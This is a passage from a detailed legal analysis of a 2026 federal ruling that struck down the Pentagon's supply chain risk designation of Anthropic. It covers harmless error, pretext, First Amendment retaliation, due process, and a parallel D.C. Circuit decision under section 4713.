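Courts apply the harmless-error rule narrowly to federal agencies. Lin quoted a standard under which a mistake is harmless only if it "clearly had no bearing" on the procedure or the substance of the decision. She also cited a case from the appeals court in Washington, under which an agency that completely fails to follow a required procedure cannot call the failure harmless if there is "any uncertainty at all" about its effect.

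The government had some evidence that another report from another office would only have delayed the designation. Hegseth had announced his decision before the formal process began, and James Harlow expected the Department to reach the same result if it had to start again.

Lin replied that Hegseth had committed himself based on the information he had, and "might have changed his mind with more complete information". That information included the Michael memo's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. If another office had assessed the risk, or someone had seriously examined testing as an alternative, Hegseth might have learned that the company had no such access. He would then have had to decide whether the remaining concerns justified the same measure.

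This reasoning is in tension with Lin's description of the designation, elsewhere in the August ruling, as a "foreordained conclusion". If Hegseth would have signed it whatever anyone told him, the missing steps did not affect his choice. But if a court excused the errors for that reason, officials could escape procedural rules by refusing to consider other views. The notice to Congress also protects against a Secretary who will not listen, so it would have served a purpose even if Hegseth had already made up his mind.

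Lin found support in a decision that the Washington appeals court had issued nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had listed Hesai as a "Chinese military company" without first letting it respond to the evidence. The judges refused to assume that a response would have made no difference.

In the Hesai case, the appeals court found only procedural errors, so it sent the listing back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, as it had done in two earlier cases about terrorist designations. Lin cancelled Anthropic's designation partly because she also found that the company did not meet the legal definition. If the skipped steps had been the only problem, the Department might have been able to keep the designation in force while it wrote the missing analysis.

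## Why did the judge conclude that the stated reasons were not the real ones?

Judge Lin doubted that fear of sabotage was the Pentagon's real reason because Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday and Emil Michael wrote down the reasons for it the following Monday. Her doubts grew when the government changed its main argument in court. Officials had also tried to work with Anthropic both before and after calling it a threat.

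In law, a pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one. In the August ruling, pretext was one of three grounds on which Lin found the designation arbitrary and capricious. She also held that the Department's reasons were implausible and contrary to the evidence, and that it had probably failed to consider milder measures. The designation would therefore have been legally vulnerable even if Pentagon officials had sincerely believed in the danger. But a court can reject a decision as pretextual even when the evidence supports that decision, so the pretext finding could matter if a higher court disagrees with Lin about the evidence.

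### How courts test for pretext

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a decision because of the reason given for it. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask every household about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the evidence showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for an agency that would request it. The Court accepted that a secretary could reasonably choose to ask about citizenship, but it sent the decision back to Ross because the voting rights explanation seemed contrived.

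Courts applying this case compare the official explanation with evidence in the record of the agency's priorities and how it reached its decision. In a passage Lin quoted, the Supreme Court wrote that agencies must "offer genuine justifications for important decisions" so that judges and the public can examine them. The Court did not need to determine Ross's real reason.

Under the test, officials may have political aims and further reasons that they don't mention. They may also ask their staff to build a case for something they already want to do. The government relied on this last point in Lin's court, citing *Biden v. Texas* (2022).

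That case concerned a program that made many asylum seekers wait in Mexico. After a lower court threw out the Biden administration's first attempt to end the program, the Homeland Security secretary reconsidered and again decided to end it. The states that had sued argued that he had never really reconsidered. The Supreme Court refused to hold his initial, or "ex ante", preference against him. The government told Lin that, by the same logic, Hegseth could start out wanting to designate Anthropic.

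Lin did not dispute the principle, but she thought the facts were too different. The Homeland Security Department had spent six weeks on a question it had already studied once, which the Supreme Court considered "a substantial window of time" for a genuine second look. Hegseth's staff had a weekend and two working days, which left much less time for an official who started with a preference to learn something that changed his mind.

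### From the order to the paperwork

| Date in 2026 | Event | Business days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, February 27 | Hegseth orders the Department to designate Anthropic | 0 |
| Monday, March 2 | Michael memo | 1 |
| Tuesday, March 3 | Hegseth signs the determination | 2 |
| Wednesday, March 4 | Hegseth's letter reaches Anthropic | 3 |

Lin wrote that the Department prepared the factual basis one business day after Hegseth's instructions and issued the designation "two business days later". The second count is correct if she counted from the order to the signed determination, or from the memo to the letter's arrival. It is wrong if she counted from the memo to the determination, because those were one business day apart. Her argument doesn't depend on the difference.

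Speed alone proves little, since security officials sometimes have to decide within hours. Michael had also been negotiating with Anthropic for three months and could have written four pages about the company from memory, though Lin does not report the government making that argument. But if Michael had come to see Anthropic as a potential saboteur during those months, he or a colleague would probably have written something down. Lin did not find "a single documented supply chain risk concern" in a record covering years of work between Anthropic and federal agencies.

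She added that the Department seemed to have first raised such concerns along with the February 27 order. That is slightly too strong, because Hegseth had threatened to use the label three days earlier. The outside vendor's report of February 26 also shows that someone was looking into the company before the order, although the report came after the threat.

The wording of Hegseth's post also suggested that he had already decided. He directed the Department to designate Anthropic and, as Lin pointed out, did not ask it to "consider" or "determine" whether it should. The memo could then only support a decision he had publicly announced as final.

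Parloff reported that at the July hearing, Lin told James Harlow, the government's lawyer, that she saw nothing in the record as of February 27 about whether Anthropic posed a threat. When Harlow began to point to the Department's documents, Lin asked how she could know that President Trump had seen them before ordering every agency to stop using Claude. Harlow told her to evaluate the President's post on its face.

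In March, the government had also struggled to explain Hegseth's post announcing a ban on business with Anthropic. One of its lawyers conceded that the ban had "no legal effect", and when Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer replied, "I don't know", according to Law & Crime's *Judge finds 'empty invocation of national security' was no 'blank check'* (2026).

Lawfare's early analysis of the dispute had warned that Hegseth's public statements "may have doomed the government's litigation posture". It also said that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability. An official who shared those concerns could have investigated them before announcing a result.

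Lin drew cautious conclusions from the dates. She wrote that the timing "raises an inference" and that the reasons "appear pretextual", and she relied more on the combination of unusual circumstances than on any one of them. She cited a 2026 opinion in which an appeals judge, Salvador Mendoza, saw similar flaws as signs of "a rushed and pre-determined agenda masked by pretext". His opinion was separate from the court's main decision, so it has less authority. The census case had also gone to trial, while Lin had to infer what officials believed from documents and sworn statements.

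### The change of argument

In his memo and his declaration of March 17, Michael mainly feared interference with Claude during a military operation. In his declaration of March 24 he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model, and the government's later briefs did the same.

Lin thought that if the government had really believed Anthropic might shut off Claude in the middle of a battle, that claim would have been central to its case. Instead, the claim disappeared within a week. At the July hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, called the shift "powerful evidence of pretext".

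The shift could also have an innocent explanation. Michael might have believed in the shutdown danger until Anthropic's evidence showed that he was wrong, and lawyers are supposed to drop claims they can't support. The government might then have fallen back on the poisoning argument, which wasn't new. Michael's memo had briefly mentioned hidden changes by the supplier.

The government told Lin that the danger Michael had emphasized was not its true concern, and it kept the designation after abandoning the main reason for it. Lin does not report the government saying that it had made a mistake. That spring, in the Washington case, Michael continued to assert that Anthropic could affect its models after delivery. He may have sincerely believed this, although his Department was telling another court that the question hardly mattered. An honest but stubborn official could have behaved in much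 the same way, so the change of argument is weaker evidence of pretext than the timing.

The planned phase-out raises a similar problem. In an emergency motion to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic pointed out that the Department was banning other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months. Continued use would leave the military exposed during an active conflict if Anthropic could turn Claude off in combat. But if the danger lay only in future versions, the Department could reasonably keep using a model it had already tested while it looked for a replacement. Lin did not cite the phase-out as evidence of pretext, but it fits the government's later argument better than the memo's.

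Judge Gregory Katsas, who had suggested setting aside the kill switch in the Washington case, also wanted to forget "all the crazy rhetoric", Axios reported. His court later found "ample support" for the parallel designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas was asking whether a sufficient reason remained without the weak ones. Lin also asked whether the Department had really acted on that reason, as the census case requires when a court suspects pretext.

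### The threat to compel Anthropic

The threat to use the Defense Production Act and the later cooperation over Anthropic's Mythos model also bear on whether the Department believed its own explanation. Lin discussed both mainly under the First Amendment claim, where she was freer to look beyond the administrative record.

Three days before he ordered the designation, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its two restrictions. Congress passed the act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, according to Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Lin wrote that using the act would have meant the company was essential to national security "rather than a threat to it".

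The Department could have answered that Anthropic was both, since, according to Ma, defense leaders had been shocked to discover how much they relied on the company. Lin does not report that the government gave this explanation.

Using the Defense Production Act would have made sense if the Department feared losing access to Claude, but not if it feared poisoned models, as the government described in court. The Department would have received Claude from a company it was forcing to act against its stated principles. Anyone who seriously expected Anthropic to hide faults in its models would have thought this made sabotage more likely.

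Hegseth threatened at the same meeting to invoke the Defense Production Act and to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Both threats had the same deadline, and Anthropic could avoid both by signing the contract. He may have been bluffing about the Defense Production Act to get better terms, but if so, the designation was probably a bargaining tactic too. Section 3252 allows the Secretary to exclude a supplier to reduce the risk of sabotage, not to improve his position in a negotiation.

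### The email of March 4

On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about their contract, thanking him for sending a draft quickly and writing, "I think we are very close here." Michael appears to have attached new contract language, which he hoped would work because he was running out of time. The next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei had resumed talks with the Pentagon.

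Two days before the email, Michael had called Anthropic hostile and "an unacceptable national security threat". Lin found the two positions "wholly inconsistent".

They are easier to reconcile if Michael thought the danger came from the contract restrictions, as he argued in part of his memo. A new contract would then have removed the danger, so he had good reason to keep trying for one. His remark about time fits this reading, since Hegseth's letter reached Anthropic the same day. But the government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, and better contract language would not have reassured an official who believed that.

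The government argued that if the dispute had really been about speech, the Department would have stopped negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. Lin thought the evidence pointed the other way, because the Department was negotiating privately while punishing the company publicly. She considered it plausible that the Department would have "quietly made a deal" once it had punished Anthropic. The government's argument also did not explain why the Department wanted a contract with a suspected saboteur.

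The same evidence could mean that officials used the designation mainly to pressure Anthropic to sign. The stated reason would still be a pretext, because Hegseth did not cite pressure as his reason. But Lin found a different motive, which was to punish the company for its speech. The evidence that the Department did not act out of fear of sabotage is stronger than the evidence for any one hidden motive. Under the census case, a court can reject a contrived reason without finding the real one.

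### Why Lin could consider the email

The email was not in the administrative record. Courts may look beyond the record when the challenger shows that the agency acted in bad faith, and Lin quoted a 2020 decision that called pretext "the paradigm of agency bad faith". The exception could become circular if a court used an outside document to prove the bad faith required to consider that document.

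Lin avoided this by first finding "significant evidence of pretext" in the record alone. She admitted the email only after that, and wrote that it was not necessary to her conclusion. If an appeals court ruled that she should have excluded it, her finding would lose its most vivid evidence but would still rest on the timing and the change of argument.

The Department would also have had trouble arguing that the email came too late to be relevant. Its own record included a March 4 news article about Amodei's leaked message to his staff, which the government used as evidence of Anthropic's hostility. Michael's friendly email was also dated March 4.

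### Working with Anthropic on Mythos

On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. The company said in a sworn statement that it briefed senior officials at several agencies before making Mythos available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, in talks the company described as "productive and constructive."

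Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was setting up rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive systems, is part of the Department of War.

These events are weaker evidence about Hegseth's motives than the March email, since they happened weeks later and mostly involved other officials. The White House might have disagreed with him about Anthropic or learned more about the company since March. It might also have decided that the benefits of Mythos outweighed the danger, perhaps with extra precautions. Lin's preliminary injunction, in force by then, stopped agencies from carrying out the ban but did not require anyone to adopt a new Anthropic model.

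Lin asked Harlow about this at the July hearing, saying the reported expansion seemed inconsistent with a belief that Anthropic would poison a model. According to Parloff, Harlow objected that the question called for confidential information about national security tools across the government. He also said that anything involving Mythos came after the designation and was outside the administrative record. When Lin suggested that people's later actions can reveal their earlier intent, he said he was not authorized to give a substantive answer that day.

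Harlow offered to discuss a written response with Anthropic's lawyers and asked for a week because so many agencies were involved. Mongan replied that the government had known about the question since Monday, three days earlier. He agreed that the question was relevant and suggested discussing it in private, but said Anthropic cared most about getting a final judgment quickly. In the August ruling four weeks later, Lin wrote that the government had submitted no evidence explaining why it would seek to work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

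## Why did the judge find that the Constitution was violated as well?

Judge Lin held that the government violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. She also held that the government violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by labeling the company a security risk without first giving it a chance to respond.

Lin's findings about section 3252 concerned only what Hegseth and the Department had done. President Trump's order to every federal agency did not rely on that law, so Lin needed constitutional grounds to stop agencies from carrying it out. The free speech claim also doesn't depend on whether officials had the power to act. An agency may drop a supplier because its prices are too high, but dropping one to punish it for criticizing the President would generally be unlawful.

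In March, Lin had called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", in a passage reproduced in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made the finding final. To establish retaliation, Anthropic had to show three things:

1. It had engaged in speech or other activity that the Constitution protects.
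2. The government's actions would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a "substantial motivating factor" in those actions.

The government would then lose unless it proved that it would have done the same thing without any wish to retaliate.

### Was a contract dispute protected speech?

The government argued that the case involved no speech, only a company refusing a contract term. Lin replied that people can say important things while bargaining. She relied on *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that public employees' unions address matters of great public concern when they negotiate with the government over pay and benefits. She also cited *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Court refused to treat a case as having no speech issues just because an official had targeted a group's business relationships.

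Anthropic had also been speaking to the public. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and on February 12 he discussed the subject with the New York Times. On February 26 he explained why Anthropic would not accept the Department's terms. Lin thought Amodei was discussing the limits of government power over a new technology, not just the details of one contract.

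Five advocacy groups and associations, including the libertarian Cato Institute and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, made a similar point in FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). They wrote that a judge on the court overseeing national security surveillance had admitted to having trouble getting full accounts of the programs. Amodei's warnings therefore added to a debate that began decades before Claude existed.

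### Would the punishment discourage others?

The government did not dispute that its actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. Trade associations told Lin that their members, many of them government contractors, feared the government would treat them similarly without any findings or process. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood the technology's dangers. These groups supported Anthropic and had their own interests, but Lin had no contrary evidence.

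The retaliation test is whether the government's action would deter an ordinary speaker, so an unusually stubborn or wealthy speaker who keeps talking can still win. The government, arguing against an injunction, pointed out that Amodei had kept talking. Lin thought Anthropic's continued freedom to speak reflected the protection of her preliminary injunction. In April, the D.C. Circuit wrote in the parallel case that Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled" during the litigation, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, but that court was deciding whether to suspend a designation as an emergency measure.

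### What the officials wrote

Lin found direct evidence of motive in Trump's and Hegseth's February 27 posts and in the Michael memo. All three mixed complaints about what Anthropic said and believed with complaints about its contract.

| Document | Rhetoric and ideology | Contract terms and control |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY"; "Leftwing nut jobs" | Anthropic wanted the Department to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" |
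| Hegseth's post | "a master class in arrogance and betrayal"; "sanctimonious rhetoric"; "corporate virtue-signaling" | Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" |
| Michael memo | Anthropic "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" | "unreasonably restrictive terms"; "an approval role in the operational decision chain" |

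Hegseth tied the "sanctimonious rhetoric" to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI. He called Anthropic's stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles" and promised to move to a "more patriotic service". Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

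Both men accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took them to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help the Department change suppliers. But in Trump's post, the accusation comes just before his complaint about the terms of service, so he may have meant that Anthropic was using its contract to control the military.

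The Michael memo is stronger evidence because it was supposed to explain the security risk soberly, yet Michael listed Anthropic's publicity among the developments that had raised the risk. Lin slightly overstated the point when she said the memo "principally" blamed the company's public conduct, since two of the four stages he described concerned contract terms or a role in approving operations. But Anthropic only had to show that its speech was a substantial factor, and Michael had named it as one.

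Lin also relied on the fact that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hegseth had already set February 27 as the deadline for Anthropic's answer. The way officials announced the measures is stronger evidence of their motives. Lin thought they had little reason to announce the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun, except to "make a public example" of the company.

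### What if Anthropic had refused quietly?

The burden then shifted to the government to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had made no public statements. It was not enough to show that it could lawfully have taken them for another reason. Its lawyers said the Department "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. They pointed out that Anthropic had spoken about AI safety for years, but the government acted only when the company refused to drop the usage restrictions.

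Hegseth's ultimatum supports this argument. He threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused to sign, and nothing in the undisputed account of the meeting suggests that he demanded silence. He then did roughly what he had threatened, so a quiet refusal might have brought the same result.

Lin gave two answers. The first relied on a court filing in which the government said it feared hidden changes to Claude no matter what rights the contract gave the government. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by signing on February 27. But the government could answer that Anthropic's refusal had destroyed its trust in the company, and that a late signature would not have restored it. In that case, the contract dispute could still have been the cause of the punishment.

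Her other, stronger answer is that the Department had worked under the same two restrictions for two years while clearing and praising Anthropic. Lin found no discussion of the company being untrustworthy or a supply chain risk until after the talks had become public. The government can reply that Anthropic had not refused "all lawful uses" before the fall of 2025 because that demand was new. Still, nobody wrote down any doubts about Anthropic's honesty while the negotiations were private.

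Lin also inferred from the continuing talks, which the government itself had cited, that officials could tolerate Anthropic's private position but not its public criticism.

Harlow argues that speech can be evidence of intent, and any court would have to take that argument seriously. The Department could certainly act if a supplier's chief executive announced that he would sabotage any model used in a war he opposed. But Amodei had said only that Anthropic would openly decline certain work.

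In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), a union argued before the federal appeals court for the western states that an executive order was retaliation, pointing in part to hostile talking points that officials had released with it. The court found that the President would have issued the order anyway for legitimate national security reasons. The government could have won here on a similar finding, but Lin considered the cases different because Trump and Hegseth had expressed their hostility in the orders themselves, while the earlier order had contained no retaliatory language.

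Lin's free speech ruling is most vulnerable on what the government would have done if Anthropic had refused quietly. A judge deciding a case without a trial has to draw reasonable inferences in favor of the losing side, and motives are often disputed. The ultimatum could support an inference that the refusal alone would have led to the designation. But the government had to prove its claim, and Lin cited only its lawyers' briefs, not a sworn statement from Hegseth about what he would have done. The D.C. Circuit later sided with the government on this question in the parallel case, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates.

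### Are the restrictions themselves a form of speech?

FIRE and the other groups argued more broadly that Anthropic expresses its values through its choices about how Claude behaves, much as a newspaper does through what it prints, and that the usage policy reinforces those choices. On this view, the Department was asking Anthropic to change its speech by demanding "all lawful uses". It would then hardly matter whether officials punished Anthropic's refusal or Amodei's statements about it, because both would be protected.

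The theory has some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that the government may not force a business to present views the business wants to exclude, even when it communicates through new technology. If the Department had ordered Anthropic to train Claude to praise the war effort, the comparison with a newspaper would be fairly close.

But the Department asked for something different. According to Parloff, Harlow said at the July hearing that it had never asked Anthropic to produce a special model and only wanted to use the existing one without outside limits. The two restrictions were contract terms limiting what a customer could do with Claude. A landlord who forbids tenants to run a business from their apartments may hold strong values, but a rule about how people use property is not obviously speech.

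Lin held that Anthropic was speaking when it told the Department, "privately and publicly", about its limits and its reasons for them. That holding protects the company's explanations, but she did not decide whether the restrictions themselves, or Claude's answers, are speech.

### Does a government contractor have weaker rights?

Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a teacher had criticized his school board in a letter to a newspaper. Under that decision, a court weighs the employee's right to speak against the employer's interest in running an effective service. An army, for example, would struggle to function if it had to keep a press officer who contradicted its commanders every day.

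In *Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court extended this approach, known as the Pickering framework, to independent contractors. The case involved a trash hauler who lost his county contract after criticizing local officials. The government wanted Lin to use the framework because it gives weight to the Department's reasons for distrusting a supplier.

Lin held that the framework didn't apply because it covers ordinary contract management, such as ending a contract or declining to award one. The government had permanently barred Anthropic from work for any federal agency and had told military contractors not to deal with it, even in private business. Lin treated these measures as an exercise of sovereign power, meaning the power to govern people and not just to manage suppliers. She added that making a public example of Anthropic was meant to influence other AI companies and defense contractors.

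At the July hearing, Lin tested the boundary with a hypothetical drone company that loses its government work. According to Parloff, Harlow said the framework would apply if the government was only managing its relationship with the company. When Lin added a billboard warning everyone else not to do business with the company, he said this was "veering more toward" sovereign or regulatory power, and Hegseth's post was very much like that billboard.

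Despite his concessions, Harlow maintained that a warning aimed at other contractors would still fall within the framework. He objected that "sovereign" was an imprecise term because everything a government does is sovereign. He also said the boycott was no longer in the case. Mongan answered for Anthropic that the post was still public.

The outcome depends partly on whether a court considers the government's actions together. The section 3252 designation covered only purchases for national security systems, so on its own it looks more like a decision about a supplier than the boycott does. Lin wrote that the government had conceded that she should consider the actions together, but Harlow seems more reluctant in Parloff's paraphrase. He told Lin that the President and the Secretary had different powers and that the defendants were "not a monolith". Mongan replied that the posts and the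 designation came within days of each other and were too entangled to separate.

### Why Anthropic would have won anyway

Lin then applied the Pickering framework in case a higher court thought she should have used it. Anthropic's evidence on retaliation also applied here, since it showed that the company had spoken about a matter of public concern and suffered for it. The government had to show that its legitimate interests outweighed Anthropic's right to speak.

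The government relied on national security, which courts treat as an interest of the highest importance. But Lin found that the measures went far beyond any danger the government had described. If the Department feared a poisoned model in a weapons system, it did not need to ban Claude from agencies that have no role in national security. The government offered no evidence that such broad measures were necessary.

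This reasoning is strongest against the two posts. The formal designation was narrower and at least covered the systems the Department said were at risk. Lin rejected it too, citing the Department's mistakes about the technology and its efforts to work with Anthropic at the same time. If a higher court accepted the fear of poisoning as genuine and reasonable, the designation might survive this test even though the boycott did not.

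Lin was also troubled by how far the government's argument could reach. At the hearing, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. In the August ruling, she noted that Harlow was "reticent to offer" a yes or no answer. According to Parloff, Harlow said the Supreme Court had never recognized pure dislike of criticism as a legitimate interest, but did not want to rule out an argument in a future case.

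Lin then described a hypothetical in which the government canceled the defense contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the President, on the grounds that it could no longer trust them. Harlow said that whether this was lawful would depend on the facts the government could present. Lin was concerned that officials could almost always describe their anger at a critic as a loss of trust. She quoted the Supreme Court's warning that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

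### When does a label require a hearing?

The due process claim does not depend on why officials acted. Even if Hegseth had sincerely feared sabotage, he might still have owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond.

Anthropic first had to show that the government had taken away something the Fifth Amendment protects. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a company must show both damage to its reputation and the loss of some legal right or benefit.

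Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, traced the doctrine to a 1971 Supreme Court case. The police chief of a small Wisconsin town had posted notices in liquor stores that named a woman and forbade selling her alcohol. The notices shamed her and took away her right to buy alcohol like everyone else. The Court held that the police chief should have notified her and given her a hearing before posting them.

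For a business, the lost right can be the chance to compete for government contracts. It doesn't have to name a particular contract it would have won. Lin found that Anthropic had lost its right to be considered for federal work and to work with defense contractors, while the government had officially labeled it an "adversary" and the President had said the company was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk".

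The government replied that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, citing news reports from April and June about its growing revenue. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction was already in force by then. The government also said that some agencies had not yet cut off Claude when the injunction stopped them. Lin answered that the orders themselves had taken away Anthropic's eligibility, even if some agencies were slow to carry them out.

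### The Hesai decision

The D.C. Circuit's Hesai decision of August 18 gave Lin a new precedent for the due process claim. Hesai makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, and its place on the Pentagon's public list made it ineligible for certain federal contracts and grants.

The appeals court held that the Secretary should have told Hesai of his plan, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before he made a final decision. A written response could be enough. The court had required similar steps for groups that the State Department was about to designate as terrorist organizations, so Lin saw no good reason to give Anthropic, a California company, less protection.

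The Pentagon had argued that a company might hide its foreign ties if warned, for example by moving assets into new firms. Garcia asked for a specific reason to expect this of Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was watching it. He contrasted Hesai's case with one in which police had seized a yacht without notice. A yacht's owner could sail it away if warned, but the Pentagon had not shown that a warning would let Hesai avoid being listed.

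The decision does not help every company that objects to a label. Four days earlier, the same court had ruled on a challenge by the drone maker DJI, which was on the same list. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, DJI won on its claim that the listing was arbitrary and capricious but lost its due process claim. For the due process claim, DJI had argued only that the label shut it out of its whole trade, while Hesai pointed to its lost eligibility for contracts.

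Anthropic's case resembled Hesai's. Lin did not decide whether the designation had also prevented Anthropic from practicing its trade. That would have been harder to show for a company with a large commercial business.

One difference between Hesai's case and Anthropic's is that Hegseth chose to publicize his decision. Congress requires the Pentagon to publish its list of Chinese military companies, but section 3252 sometimes allows it to keep an exclusion confidential. If Hegseth had confidentially excluded Anthropic from one weapons purchase, the company would have had a weaker claim that he had damaged its reputation.

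### How much process did Anthropic deserve?

To decide what the government owed Anthropic, Lin used the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court weighs the government's interest in avoiding extra safeguards against the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the value of those safeguards. Lin acknowledged that both sides could have strong interests, since Anthropic's reputation was at stake and a genuine, urgent threat to national security would weigh heavily in the government's favor.

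The risk of a mistake weighed strongly in Anthropic's favor, because a short exchange could have corrected the Department's misunderstanding of the technology.

To defend itself, Anthropic needed to know why officials thought it might tamper with its models, but it learned this only after it had sued. Before then, it knew that the Department objected to its terms. Hegseth had also threatened the designation three days in advance, but he told the company only what it had to sign. Trump's and Hegseth's posts gave Anthropic no way to object to the agencies.

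The government could have justified acting without warning by showing that it had no time to wait. Courts let officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without notice, for example, because the group might otherwise move it. Lin found no comparable emergency, since the Department itself decided when to install any new version of Claude.

The government said it was enough that Anthropic could seek a remedy later, since Hegseth's letter gave the company 30 days to ask for reconsideration and it could also go to court. Lin replied that a later hearing is acceptable only when officials have a strong reason for acting first. By the time anyone considered Anthropic's side, agencies had begun dropping Claude and customers were asking whether they could safely work with the company.

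Finally, the government argued that it had satisfied due process because section 3252 lets the Department limit what it discloses. But the government offered no evidence that a need for secrecy had prevented it from giving Anthropic notice.

Under Lin's ruling, the Department may still make a designation without a prior hearing in a real emergency, or against foreign actors or hostile parties that do little federal business. But Anthropic was an American company with many federal customers.

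### The claim that failed

Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded the powers of his office. The argument relied on *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The Court held that a president's order must rest on a law passed by Congress or on the Constitution. Anthropic said neither allowed Trump to order every agency to stop using its products.

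Lin said Anthropic had not done enough to prove this. The company mentioned four contracting statutes and Congress's control of federal spending only in passing. The Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds his authority under a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump clearly lacked any constitutional authority of his own to direct the agencies' purchasing, and it did not.

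The loss made little difference to Anthropic because the First and Fifth Amendment findings already covered the Presidential Directive. But Lin did not hold that a president lacks the power to order agencies to stop buying from a company, so a future president could still claim it if the order was not retaliatory and the company had received any process it was due.

On a separate claim, Lin ruled against nine agencies that had cut off Claude, because they had carried out unconstitutional measures. Federal law forbids agencies to issue orders or impose sanctions without legal authority. The agencies said they had been doing "internal IT housekeeping", but their own messages suggested otherwise. State Department staff, for instance, were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "[p]er POTUS", meaning on the President's orders. If a higher court reversed both constitutional findings, Anthropic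 would probably lose much of this claim too.

Lin left several of Anthropic's other theories undecided, including that the government discriminated against its viewpoint and that due process protected a property interest it held. She did not need to decide either one because Anthropic had already won on retaliation and on its lost eligibility for contracts. Her ruling therefore does not settle whether a company's choices about how to train an AI model are themselves protected speech.

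## Why did another court uphold a designation arising from the same dispute?

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" might do to a military system, while section 4713 is broader and concerns what "any person" might do to a product. On September 25, 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges held that Anthropic fit section 4713's definition even if its motives were good. They had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned blog post that quotes the opinion at length.

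The wording of the laws explains only part of the split. The two courts also disagreed about whether Hegseth had properly ruled out milder measures, whether he could act before hearing from Anthropic, and whether he was punishing the company for its speech.

### How the two laws differ

Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for work on the agency's behalf. As under section 3252, the official must first find in writing that the bar is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

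| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Secretary of War and the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of an agency |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
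| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology products, and the information on them |
| Notice to the supplier | None | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court, under the general law on agency decisions | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

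The two definitions are so similar that Congress probably started from the older one. It replaced "adversary", "subvert" and "degrade", which all suggest hostility or damage, with more neutral words, but kept "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority in Washington relied on the new words, while the dissenting judge relied on those Congress had kept.

Section 4713 also covers systems that section 3252 does not. If the Army ran its payroll with Claude, section 3252 would not apply, because payroll is a routine business system. Section 4713 could apply, because payroll software is information technology.

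Section 4713 gives suppliers more procedural protection than section 3252. In an early analysis, Lawfare wrote that Hegseth's February 27 announcement had "all the hallmarks" of section 3252, because it took effect immediately and did not mention notice or a chance to respond. Hegseth then used both laws, invoking section 4713's urgency exception to skip the advance notice it normally requires.

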